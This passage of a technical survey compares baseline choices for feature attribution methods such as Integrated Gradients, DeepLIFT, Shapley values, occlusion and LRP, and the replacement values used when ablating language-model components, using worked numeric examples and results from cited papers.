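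Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined the Integrated Gradients path in a LLaMA-3.2 model, using an example in which the word "Columbia" leads the model to predict that a person is "liberal". The gradient at the real input highlighted "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave disproportionately large scores to the first tokens. Near the baseline, at α ≈ 0.01, the gradients were large and almost entirely concentrated on those tokens, so this part of the path dominated the average. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the highest values.

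Liu and colleagues blame the distortion on inputs unlike real data and on the attention sink, transformers' tendency to direct much of their attention to the first tokens. They don't discuss normalisation, but the RMSNorm formula implies large gradients near zero. They demonstrate the distortion on only one sentence and were promoting a rival method, so it's unclear how common it is.

A transformer's architecture could favour early tokens near zero even without a learned attention sink. When the normalised vectors are tiny, the model spreads its attention almost evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. Ignoring skip connections, two such layers applied to a three-token text give the first token 61% of the influence on the last position, the second 28% and the third 11%. These percentages depend only on token order, so the part of the path nearest to zero can add to a token's score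 because it comes early in the text.

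## What other baselines offer and which question each answers

Some would dispute that a non-zero baseline distorts the scores, because people usually explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review of social-science research by Miller, who found that explanations always have the form "Why P rather than Q?" In feature attribution, the baseline supplies the Q. If the baseline is the average input, the scores explain why the output differs from the output for the average input. An effect that both inputs share doesn't help explain that difference, so on this view masking removes only what is irrelevant to the question. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that people who want an explanation should deliberately choose reference inputs that fit the contrast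 they care about, and not treat the choice as an implementation detail.

### One climate prediction, four baselines

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, give an example in which this works well. They used 80 runs of a climate model covering the years 1850 to 2100. All the runs have the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, but each has its own natural variability, such as the timing of El Niño. They trained a network on 70 of the runs to take a map of one year's temperatures in one run, with 10,512 points, and predict that year's global temperature averaged over all the runs. To do this, the network has to detect the warming and ignore the natural variability. Its average error on the other ten runs was about 0.07°C.

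They then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one of the runs, with four baselines:

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Sum of scores | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
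| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values, gave almost identical maps. The differences between the rows therefore come from the baselines.

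With a baseline of zeros, the tropics score high because they are far warmer than 0°C. The other baselines already include most of that heat, so many tropical regions no longer stand out. This is masking, but it is useful to someone who wants to know which regions show the warming since the nineteenth century. A baseline of zeros would obscure those regions, because about 14 of the 15.4 degrees are unrelated to the warming.

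### When the contrast is the wrong one

The contrastive view is convincing if the user intended the comparison and the explanation states it. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026), for example, uses a resting electrocardiogram as the baseline because rest is a neutral physiological state. Its scores therefore describe a departure from rest, and a doctor could read them that way.

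The defence fails if someone reads the score as the feature's whole effect. Suppose a linear credit model deducts 3 points for every $1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes the average amount, $2,000. With a mean baseline, debt gets a score of 0. This correctly answers how much debt contributes to the difference between the applicant's result and the average applicant's. But an applicant who concluded that the debt did no harm would be wrong, since paying it off would add 6 points.

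Readers can only avoid this mistake if they know the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues observed in 2022 that geoscientists who used attribution methods typically didn't discuss it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a review of the field, advises choosing the baseline deliberately. It also notes that when the inputs are standardised climate anomalies, the zero baseline implied by Gradient × Input represents the long-term average climate.

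A contrast between two outputs also doesn't determine the scores. Many different temperature maps would lead the network to predict 14.1°C, and each could give different scores if used as the baseline. The question "Why 15.4°C rather than 14.1°C?" therefore doesn't identify a baseline, whereas "Which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880?" does.

### Zeros and inputs the network never saw

If every baseline answers some question, zeros do too, but that question may be strange. Dejl and colleagues concede that an input of zeros is often unlike the training data. Training fits a network only to the examples in that data, so its behaviour on other inputs is largely accidental.

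Consider two networks that take a person's age and were trained only on adults:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(18 − x)

Networks f and g give the same output for every age from 18 upwards, so data from adults can't favour one over the other. But at age 0, f outputs 0 and g outputs 18. For a 40-year-old, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives age a score of 40 in f and 22 in g. With a baseline of 45, the score is −5 in both. The zero baseline leaks nothing in either network, but its scores depend on how the network behaves at ages missing from its training data.

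Mamalakis and colleagues note that an all-zero map was in neither their training data nor their test data. The network gave a reasonable output for it, close to 0°C, but the training did not require this. The same problem affects the rest of the path in Integrated Gradients. Halfway between the zero map and the 2022 map, every temperature in degrees Celsius is half its real value, and no year in the data looked like that.

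Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, nevertheless defend the all-zero image. They argue that people describe a picture relative to complete blackness, just as they measure a car's speed against stationary objects. They accept that a black image isn't neutral for a network. DETR, a model that finds objects in images, still draws boxes on a black image and assigns class scores to them. Cui and Fan take these outputs as the starting point because they consider it almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input. Other researchers have tried to do that, while the simplest alternatives to zeros use averages of the data instead.

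### Means, medians and many baselines at once

A mean baseline sets every feature to its average in the training data, and a median baseline sets it to the middle value. Each value is within its feature's range, but the combination may be unrealistic. These values enter the first layer's weighted sums unless the coding has already moved the mean or median to zero. A feature whose value equals its baseline gets a score of zero, however large its weight. For categorical features, which have no meaningful average, Dejl and colleagues consider zero reasonable but also suggest the most common category or a base category from the field.

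In some data, a baseline of zeros would give more features a score of zero than a baseline of means does. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at any time. About 87% of the values are zero, and with a baseline of zeros, one of the paper's methods would give every inactive feature a score of zero. The paper therefore uses the mean of 100 training examples. In a linear model, an inactive feature with weight wᵢ then scores −wᵢ times its mean, so the score reflects its absence, but a feature whose value equals its mean scores zero. A baseline of medians would often be no different from zeros, since the median of a feature that is inactive in most examples is zero.

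Expected Gradients, introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), avoids choosing a single baseline. It averages the Integrated Gradients scores over many baselines from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ of [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα]

In practice, a program repeatedly draws a random training example x′ and a random position α on the path, and averages the results. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over all baselines. They answer the question of why this output differs from the model's average prediction.

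Averaging does not keep the baselines' values out of the computation. In a linear model, the gradient is always wᵢ, so the score is

average of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of x′ᵢ)

which is the same as the score with a single mean baseline. The applicant with average debt would still get a zero for debt.

In a nonlinear network, the two can differ. Take the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the input (2, 1) and four equally common training examples: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The mean of these examples is (½, ½).

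| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| The mean, (½, ½) | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| All four examples (Expected Gradients) | 2.75 | −0.5 | 2.25 |

Two of the four examples have the same value of x₂ as the input and give x₂ a score of 0, while the other two give it −1. Expected Gradients therefore misses half of the effect of x₂, whereas a single baseline with the same x₂ as the input would miss all of it. The score of x₁ is lower than with the mean baseline because the ReLU's input starts below the threshold when the baseline is (0, 1).

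### An early comparison on tabular data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, made what they considered the first experimental comparison of common baselines on tabular data. They tested six:

- a constant, such as zero
- the expected value over a sample of training data
- a blurred copy of the input, in which each feature mixes with its neighbours in the table
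- the input with normally distributed noise
- random values from each feature's whole range
- the training example furthest from the input

They combined each baseline with four attribution methods (DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values without using the model's internals). The five datasets ranged from COMPAS, with 7,214 people and 11 features, to motion-sensor recordings with 10,299 examples and 561 features. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the fall in the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that remains informative when one class is rare. A steep fall suggests that the model relied on those features.

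No baseline was best everywhere. On average, the constant, expected-value, blurred and noisy baselines did about equally well. The random-value and furthest-example baselines did worse, and often did little or no better than a random baseline. On the credit-card fraud data, all the baselines performed equally well. Haug and colleagues suggest that scores become more useful the closer a baseline is to the distribution of the data, but they leave testing this to later work.

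The results give little evidence about whether zeros are better than means, because Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, which made zero the mean of each one. They coded the categories as whole numbers, so zero stood for whichever category happened to come first. Replacing features with noise also tests only whether the ranking found important features, not whether each score contains the feature's full effect.

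### Baselines with a neutral output

Another approach looks for baseline inputs that produce a neutral output. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* defines neutral as the output at which a decision changes, such as a 50% probability of default if a bank rejects everyone above that level. The scores then explain why a customer is on one side of the threshold.

Many inputs would produce an output of 50%, so the paper adds a rule to treat the features equally. In a model with a single neuron, each feature with a positive weight takes its value at the same percentile p of the data, and each feature with a negative weight takes its value at percentile 1 − p. As p increases from 0 to 1, the output rises continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must pass through the neutral value.

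For example, suppose the model is sigmoid(2x₁ − x₂) and both features are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The rule gives x₁ = p and x₂ = 1 − p, so the weighted sum is 3p − 1. The sum is zero, and the output is 50%, when p = ⅓. The baseline is therefore (⅓, ⅔). Its two values contribute ⅔ and −⅔ to the sum, and the output is neutral only because these contributions cancel. As with the earlier output-neutral baselines, masking remains possible, since a customer with x₂ = ⅔ would get a score of zero for that feature.

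In deeper networks, the method repeats this search backwards through the layers, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The paper reports tests on 100 synthetic datasets and about 300 credit-card customers. When features were replaced with their baseline values, only the neutral baseline always brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. Reaching zero follows from the definition, however, because an input with every feature at its neutral baseline value must produce the neutral output.

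A second test involved retraining the model after replacing the top-ranked features with their averages. Baselines drawn from the data did best on the synthetic sets, followed by zeros and the neutral baseline, but the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data.

*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) uses a different neutral point, the prediction someone would make without knowing anything about the case. This is the average outcome for regression and the share of each class for classification. Suppose 5% of customers default and the bank's threshold is 50%. For a customer with a predicted risk of 20%, the scores must explain either a high risk or a low one, depending on whether the neutral point is the default rate or the threshold.

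Hentschel also replaces the single baseline with a distribution. The method weights each training example according to how close its prediction is to the neutral one, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral. The final scores are the weighted average of the Integrated Gradients scores computed with each example as the baseline. Because every baseline is a real input, this avoids the off-data problem at the start of the path.

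One of Hentschel's examples has an exact solution:

f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and follow a normal distribution. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input is only 1, because the square makes the function nonlinear. Hentschel's formulas give the following scores for the input (3, 1), where f is 5:

| Baselines | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores |
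|---|---|---|---|
| The mean, (0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All the data (Expected Gradients) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Data with neutral predictions | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

The mean baseline explains the difference from 1, while the others explain the difference from the neutral prediction of 2. The feature x₂ is added to the rest of the function and has a value of 1, so its effect relative to zero is 1. With the neutral examples as the baseline, it scores only 0.56, because inputs with a neutral prediction tend to have a higher x₂ than average, and their mean of 0.44 is subtracted from the feature's value.

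Hentschel sees this as real information about how the input differs from typical neutral cases, and for that question the score is correct. The method is also more stable than Expected Gradients. In this example, its scores have about a quarter of the variance across baselines, so it needs fewer baselines for the same precision.

Hentschel's companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), uses the same idea to choose reference examples for Shapley values. Even when those examples are real, the method can still evaluate unrealistic inputs, because it combines some features of the explained input with others from a reference example. Hentschel notes that any set of reference examples corresponds to some contrastive question, and that the analyst needs a set that matches the question they intended. Someone who asks why a bank rejected an application rather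 than accepting it should compare it with accepted applications, not neutral ones.

Tan defines neutral for classifiers as maximum entropy. The entropy of the class probabilities is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

and it is highest when all the classes are equally likely. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the input in small steps that increase H, produces a baseline that serves for every prediction of that network. Tan argues that zeros seem uninformative to people and that means are uninformative with respect to the data, whereas this baseline is uninformative to the model itself.

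To test the idea, Tan made small datasets in which only some features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. Among baselines with the same value in every feature, those with the highest entropy came close to producing the most accurate scores. Handwritten digits had no known correct explanation, so Tan used the combined results of several attribution methods as the reference. The baselines that agreed best with this combination were again close to those with the highest entropy for two networks, but less close for two others. Agreement with other methods is weak evidence of accuracy, since all the methods may share the same faults.

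A maximum entropy baseline constrains only the model's output, so the baseline's values can still leak into the feature scores. The same is true of the earlier procedure that adjusted a black image until all classes were about equally probable.

Ren and colleagues optimised baseline values by considering the effects that a baseline leaves behind or creates, as well as the output. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), a version of the same work, also tests these values on handwritten digits for which a decision tree supplied the correct Shapley values. The optimised values gave more accurate scores than the other baselines, but they can still be non-zero, like the earlier baseline (2, 3).

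### Baselines made for one input

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, argue that no fixed baseline suits every image. A black baseline hides dark objects, a blurred one works badly on images that are already blurred, and a noisy one produces erratic scores for neighbouring pixels. A network trained on blurred images may be more confident about the blurred baseline than about the original image.

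Their method, UNI, makes a new baseline for each image in three steps:

1. It changes the network's weights slightly, in the direction that most increases the error on this image, which gives a copy that has partly "unlearned" it.
2. It searches for a small change to the image that makes the original network respond as the unlearned copy does to the unchanged image. After each step of the search, it rescales the change to a fixed size.
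3. It uses the changed image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients in the original network.

Because the change is small, the baseline contains nearly everything in the image, and nearly all of its values enter the computation. In a linear model with weights of 2 on x₁ and −1 on x₂, for example, the output falls fastest when x₁ decreases by twice as much as x₂ increases. If the search finds this change, the scores are in the ratio 2 × 2 to −1 × −1, or 4 to 1, and both are positive. They would be the same for any input, even one in which x₁ is zero. Such scores measure which small changes would make the network less confident, not how much each feature contributed to the output.

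Choi and colleagues deliberately keep the baseline close to the input, because the conflict Srinivas and Fleuret proved between completeness and purely local scores can disappear only if both points lie in the same linear region. They also want the network's confidence to increase steadily along the path. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that confidence never falls. UNI's baselines scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on six image classifiers, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for standard Integrated Gradients. A short path from a baseline designed to lower confidence should score well on this measure, which doesn't test for masking.

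*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) chooses baselines using an evaluation metric that scores the quality of each explanation. It draws baselines from a mixture of five types: constant values, blurred copies, uniform noise, noise centred on the input, and training examples. It learns which types tend to score well on the chosen metric for a given kind of image. For each new image, it produces explanations from different baselines and keeps the highest-scoring one. It applies these baselines to the network's internal activations as well as its inputs.

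BEE did better than 13 other methods on eight metrics and five network architectures. This is impressive as optimisation, but a method that uses metrics to select explanations is expected to do well on them. Some of the metrics also use a baseline themselves, so they may favour particular baselines. The bigger difficulty is interpreting the feature scores. One image's scores may be relative to a blurred copy and the next image's relative to noise, and neither comparison comes from a question a user asked. The procedure penalises a baseline for hiding a feature's effect only if the metric happens to detect it.

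### The nearest example of another class

Mamalakis and colleagues think that classification usually needs only one baseline, an uninformative one, because the classes already supply the contrast. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, show why this may not be enough. Suppose a network sorts pictures of fruit into apples, oranges and bananas. Shape is a good reason for calling a picture an apple rather than a banana. But apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of why the network chose apple over orange should point to colour.

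The usual approach is to explain the difference between the "apple" and "orange" outputs, with a baseline of zeros. But the probability of "orange" is likely to stay close to zero along the path from a black image to the apple. Its gradients then contribute almost nothing, and the result is an ordinary explanation of "apple".

Shih and colleagues instead use the closest realistic picture of an orange as the baseline. The closest training example may still be quite different, so they generate one with a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates images while another tries to tell them from real ones. They look for an image x̃ that minimises

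‖x − x̃‖ − log R(x̃) − log S(x̃)

where R is the probability that the image is realistic and S is the probability that it belongs to the other class. The three terms keep the baseline close to the original, realistic and in the right class. The network being explained supplies S, so the baseline reflects what that network considers an orange.

This method relies on masking. The baseline is as round as the apple, so roundness contributes equally to both runs and largely disappears from the scores, leaving the colour. But roundness may have been essential, so someone who wanted to know why the network identified an apple at all would be misled in the same way as the applicant with average debt.

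The quality of the generated image also matters, because any unnecessary change, such as a different background, can receive a score. Shih and colleagues found that without the closeness term, the generated images could move further from the original. When they left the explained network out of the training, the explanations failed a test that randomises the network's weights and checks whether the explanations change.

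## Which attribution methods are affected

Most of the examples so far have used DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, where the baseline enters every step of the calculation. Other methods use it more sparingly or have no place for one. The neuron f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) with the input (2, 1) shows how much this matters. Its output is 3 for the input and 0 for both baselines in the table:

| Method | Where the baseline enters | Scores with (0, 0) | Scores with (0, 1) |
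|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, CAFE | a reference run of every neuron | 4 and −1 | 3 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | a path of mixed inputs | 4 and −1 | 3 and 0 |
| Shapley values | features swapped in every combination | 3.5 and −0.5 | 3 and 0 |
| Occlusion | features swapped one at a time | 3 and −1 | 3 and 0 |
| Gradient × Input, LRP | an implied zero | 4 and −1 | 4 and −1 |
| Plain gradient | nowhere | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |

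With the baseline (0, 1), every method that accepts a baseline no longer shows the negative effect of x₂, because x₂ has the same value in the baseline and the input. The methods differ in the score they give x₁, whose baseline value is 0 in both columns.

### Reference runs and paths

The first layer of DeepLIFT's reference run mixes the baseline values of all the features, so the baseline value of x₂ can lower the score of x₁. CAFE is vulnerable to the same problem because its reference run drops the bias terms but keeps the baseline values. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines and needs a reference run for each.

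Every point on the Integrated Gradients path is a blend of the baseline and the input, (1 − α)x′ + αx, so the baseline can affect the scores even though the method stores no reference activations. A tenth of the way along the path, the network's input still includes 90% of each baseline value. With the baseline (0, 1), the neuron is inactive for the first quarter of the path, which reduces x₁'s score by a quarter. GradientSHAP, a sampling version of Expected Gradients, evaluates the same kind of blend.

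The two approaches can give different results when a network multiplies features. Ancona and colleagues give an example where the Rescale rule fails completeness, the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). The output rises from 0 at a baseline of zeros to 1 at the input (2, 1). Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The version of DeepLIFT that they analysed gives 1 and 1, because it uses the ordinary gradient at the multiplication, computed at the input without the reference run.

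### Features swapped into the input

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the network again and records the change:

scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

With a baseline of zeros, replacing x₁ gives ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so x₁ scores 3 − 0 = 3. Replacing x₂ gives ReLU(4 − 0) = 4, so x₂ scores 3 − 4 = −1. The other features keep their real values each time, so their baseline values don't affect the score. Occlusion can therefore mask a feature's effect, but it can't redistribute scores between features as DeepLIFT does.

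However, occlusion does not satisfy completeness. The scores of 3 and −1 add up to 2, although the output rises by 3. It also misses features that can substitute for each other. If a network returns the larger of two numbers and both are 1, replacing either one with 0 doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

Ancona and colleagues found a case of this in a network that recognised a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while occlusion did not. When they replaced pixels in order of score, the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that the pixels in the middle mattered together, though none mattered much alone.

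Shapley values deal with such groups by switching features from their baseline values to their real ones in every possible order. Let v(S) be the network's output when the features in the set S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where S contains the features that come before i in a given order. Two features need four runs:

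| Features at their real values | Output with baseline (0, 0) | Output with baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | ReLU(0 − 0) = 0 | ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 |
| x₁ only | ReLU(4 − 0) = 4 | ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 |
| x₂ only | ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 |
| both | ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 | ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 |

With the baseline (0, 0), adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 4, and adding x₂ then lowers it to 3, so their effects are 4 and −1. Adding x₂ first leaves the output at 0, and adding x₁ then raises it to 3, so the effects are 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The averages are (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 for x₁ and (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 for x₂. Half of the effect of x₂ is missing even with this zero baseline because a ReLU that already outputs 0 can't go any lower, so the missing half isn't leakage.

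With the baseline (0, 1), x₁ raises the output by 3 in both orders and x₂ never changes it, which gives 3 and 0.

Both baselines produce the same output when neither feature has its real value. Their outputs differ when only x₁ has its real value and x₂ is still at its baseline. Hentschel makes the general point that the starting output depends only on the average prediction over the reference examples, while the intermediate runs depend on all of their values. Two sets of reference examples can therefore give the same starting output but different Shapley values.

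Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the network on every combination of features, so practitioners use approximations. Shapley sampling uses a random sample of the orders in which features can be added. KernelSHAP runs the network on a sample of feature combinations and fits a weighted linear model, with weights chosen so that its coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Both methods use the same mixed inputs as the exact calculation, so neither prevents the baseline's values from distorting the scores.

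LIME also fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, but it gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If it alters features by switching them to baseline values, it fits the model to the four runs above. With equal weights and a baseline of zeros, the fitted coefficients are 3.5 and −0.5, the same as the Shapley values. As the weight of the run with neither feature falls to zero, the coefficients become 3 and −1, the same as the occlusion scores. With a baseline of (0, 1), they are 3 and 0 for any weights.

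Swapping features can show when one feature is suppressing another, an advantage that has little to do with the choice of baseline. At the input (1, 3), the neuron's weighted sum is −1 and it outputs 0. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LRP and Gradient × Input all give both features zero, even with a baseline of zeros. Occlusion gives 0 and −2, and the Shapley values are 1 and −1, which shows that x₂ is suppressing x₁. Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the neurons in feed-forward networks take part in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss.

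### An implied zero

Cui and Fan describe Gradient × Input as Integrated Gradients with a single step and a baseline of zeros, because it multiplies the gradient by xᵢ, the feature's distance from zero. The network never runs on those zeros, so no baseline value can leak, and the user has no baseline to set.

The scores still rely on a comparison with zero, which depends on how the features are coded. Subtracting 1 from both features, as in the earlier recoding of this neuron, changes the scores to 2 and 0.

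In LRP, a neuron's relevance is the share of the output that the backward pass assigns to it. The basic rule for calculating it is

rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) rⱼ

rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zⱼ is its weighted sum, including the bias term. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In the example, x₁ receives (4/3) × 3 = 4 and x₂ receives (−1/3) × 3 = −1.

Ancona and colleagues worked out when these methods give the same scores:

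| Methods that agree | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Gradient × Input and LRP | every activation function is a ReLU |
| LRP and DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros | no bias terms, and every activation function returns 0 at 0 |
| All three | only ReLUs, no bias terms and a baseline of zeros |
| All three, Integrated Gradients and occlusion | a baseline of zeros and a model in which the features' effects simply add up |

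Gradient × Input and LRP agree in ReLU networks because LRP's multiplier f(z)/z is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, the same as the gradient. They also agree when the network has bias terms, but bias terms make both methods differ from DeepLIFT. For the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, Gradient × Input and LRP give scores of 4 and −1, while DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives 2.67 and −0.67.

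The five methods rarely all agree, but Ancona and colleagues found that they did in a shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of the others.

### Baselines hidden inside the network

An implied zero baseline is harder to interpret when it lies in a hidden layer. LayerCAM, for image classifiers, and ODAM, for object detectors, draw heatmaps from feature maps, which are grids of activations in a hidden layer. Both methods multiply activations by gradients, so they amount to Gradient × Input for the part of the network after that layer. LayerCAM also discards negative gradients.

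Cui and Fan point out that the hidden baseline of these methods is a feature map of zeros. Such a map adds nothing to the weighted sums in the next layer, so it leaks nothing there. But they also point out that nobody can identify a unique image that would produce it, so a reader can't tell what the photograph is compared with in the heatmap.

To fix this, they run a black image through the first part of the network, use the resulting feature map as the baseline, and apply Integrated Gradients from there. They judge the result by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output it should equal. On 1,194 photographs, the error for the class probabilities of the object detector DETR was 0.98 with ODAM, 0.27 with their method at the same layer, and 0.03 with their method at a later layer. ODAM took about 3 minutes, while their method took 169 minutes at the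 same layer and 36 at the later one.

The criticism of the hidden baseline is fair, but these numbers don't support it directly. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness with any baseline if it uses enough steps, so a small error shows that the calculation is accurate but doesn't show that black is a good reference. Cui and Fan say that comparing the errors is not strictly appropriate because the baselines differ. In a second experiment, on the image classifier VGG, LayerCAM's error at the earliest layer they tested was 288. Keeping the negative gradients reduced it to 9.3 without changing the hidden baseline, so most of the error had another cause.

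### No baseline at all

A plain gradient needs no reference input, implied or explicit, so reference leakage can't affect it. It also doesn't measure a feature's contribution to the output. The gradient of the example neuron is (2, −1) whenever the neuron is active, whether x₁ is 2 or 2,000.

Gradients most visibly miss effects that have levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of zero at x = 2. Dejl and colleagues note that the same can happen when a classifier's score for the predicted class is already very high. For instance, a sigmoid output with a weighted sum of 10 is 0.99995, and its gradient is about 0.00005. The features that produced the high score would then all appear nearly irrelevant.

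SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, helps only if some copies land where the curve still slopes. At x = 2, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts about 2% of the copies below 1, so the average gradient is 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.16. The user no longer has to choose a baseline but does have to choose the noise level, which also affects the scores.

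### Replacing activations in language models

Researchers who study language models often want to score parts of the network instead of input features. A component may be an attention head, which moves information between words, or one of the feed-forward blocks that process each word separately. To measure its importance, they replace its activation while the model is running and record how much the predictions change, a procedure called ablation. It is occlusion applied inside the network, and it needs a replacement value for the same reason that occlusion needs a baseline. The usual choices are:

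- zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero
- mean ablation, which uses its average over a set of prompts
- resample ablation, which uses its value on another, randomly chosen prompt
- counterfactual ablation, which uses its value on a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the names

Mean and resample ablation are easy to confuse. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of different activations. Suppose a component's value is −1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, and this value feeds into a ReLU. Under mean ablation, the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1. Under resample ablation, it outputs 0 or 3, which averages to 1.5.

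Masking has a direct counterpart in ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between the chosen prompts and preserve whatever is constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head sends the same useful signal on every prompt, such as that a name should come next, mean ablation will make the head look unimportant. This can help researchers who want to ignore general grammar and isolate one task.

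Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, a value the rest of the network may never have received from it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

### When the replacement carries information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts other information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or which can contradict the remaining components so badly that later activations become incoherent.

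Their example is a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a log loss of about 0.69. Replacing the component's value with its value on the other input makes the model assign 100% probability to the wrong label, so the loss is infinite. The replacement is a realistic activation, so staying close to real data doesn't prevent spoofing.

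To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones, on average over the task. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant, because a random replacement's loss is an average of the losses from different constants. Since the best constant also contains no information about the individual input, they attribute any extra damage from other replacements to spoofing.

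They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each of its 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn:

| Replacement | Average damage to the predictions | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this, for the median component |
|---|---|---|
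| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% |
| Value on a random prompt | 0.0559 | 18% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% |
| Value on a matched prompt | 0.0296 | 89% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

By this account, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from using zero as the replacement value. The reasoning is sound if importance means information about the particular prompt. But the optimal constant is fitted to the task, so it can still supply a signal that every prompt in the task needs. Optimal ablation therefore reduces spoofing but can still mask constant effects.

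Li and Janson also mention that training the network with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, can make zero neutral. The network then learns to treat zero as missing information. However, this produces a different network from the one that needed explaining, and probably one that spreads its computation over more components.

### What later studies found

In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) found that the replacement value has a large effect in image models, and they compare this to the reference-point problem in attribution. These models have registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and hold general information. Setting the DINOv3 model's registers to zero reduced its classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their means, matched random noise or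 the registers of other images left accuracy at 62.0% or 62.1%. The model needed plausible register values, but they didn't have to come from the image it was classifying.

A mean isn't always harmless, though. The content of the token that summarises the whole image did depend on the image, and replacing it with its mean cut accuracy to 0.1%, the same as with zeros and no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

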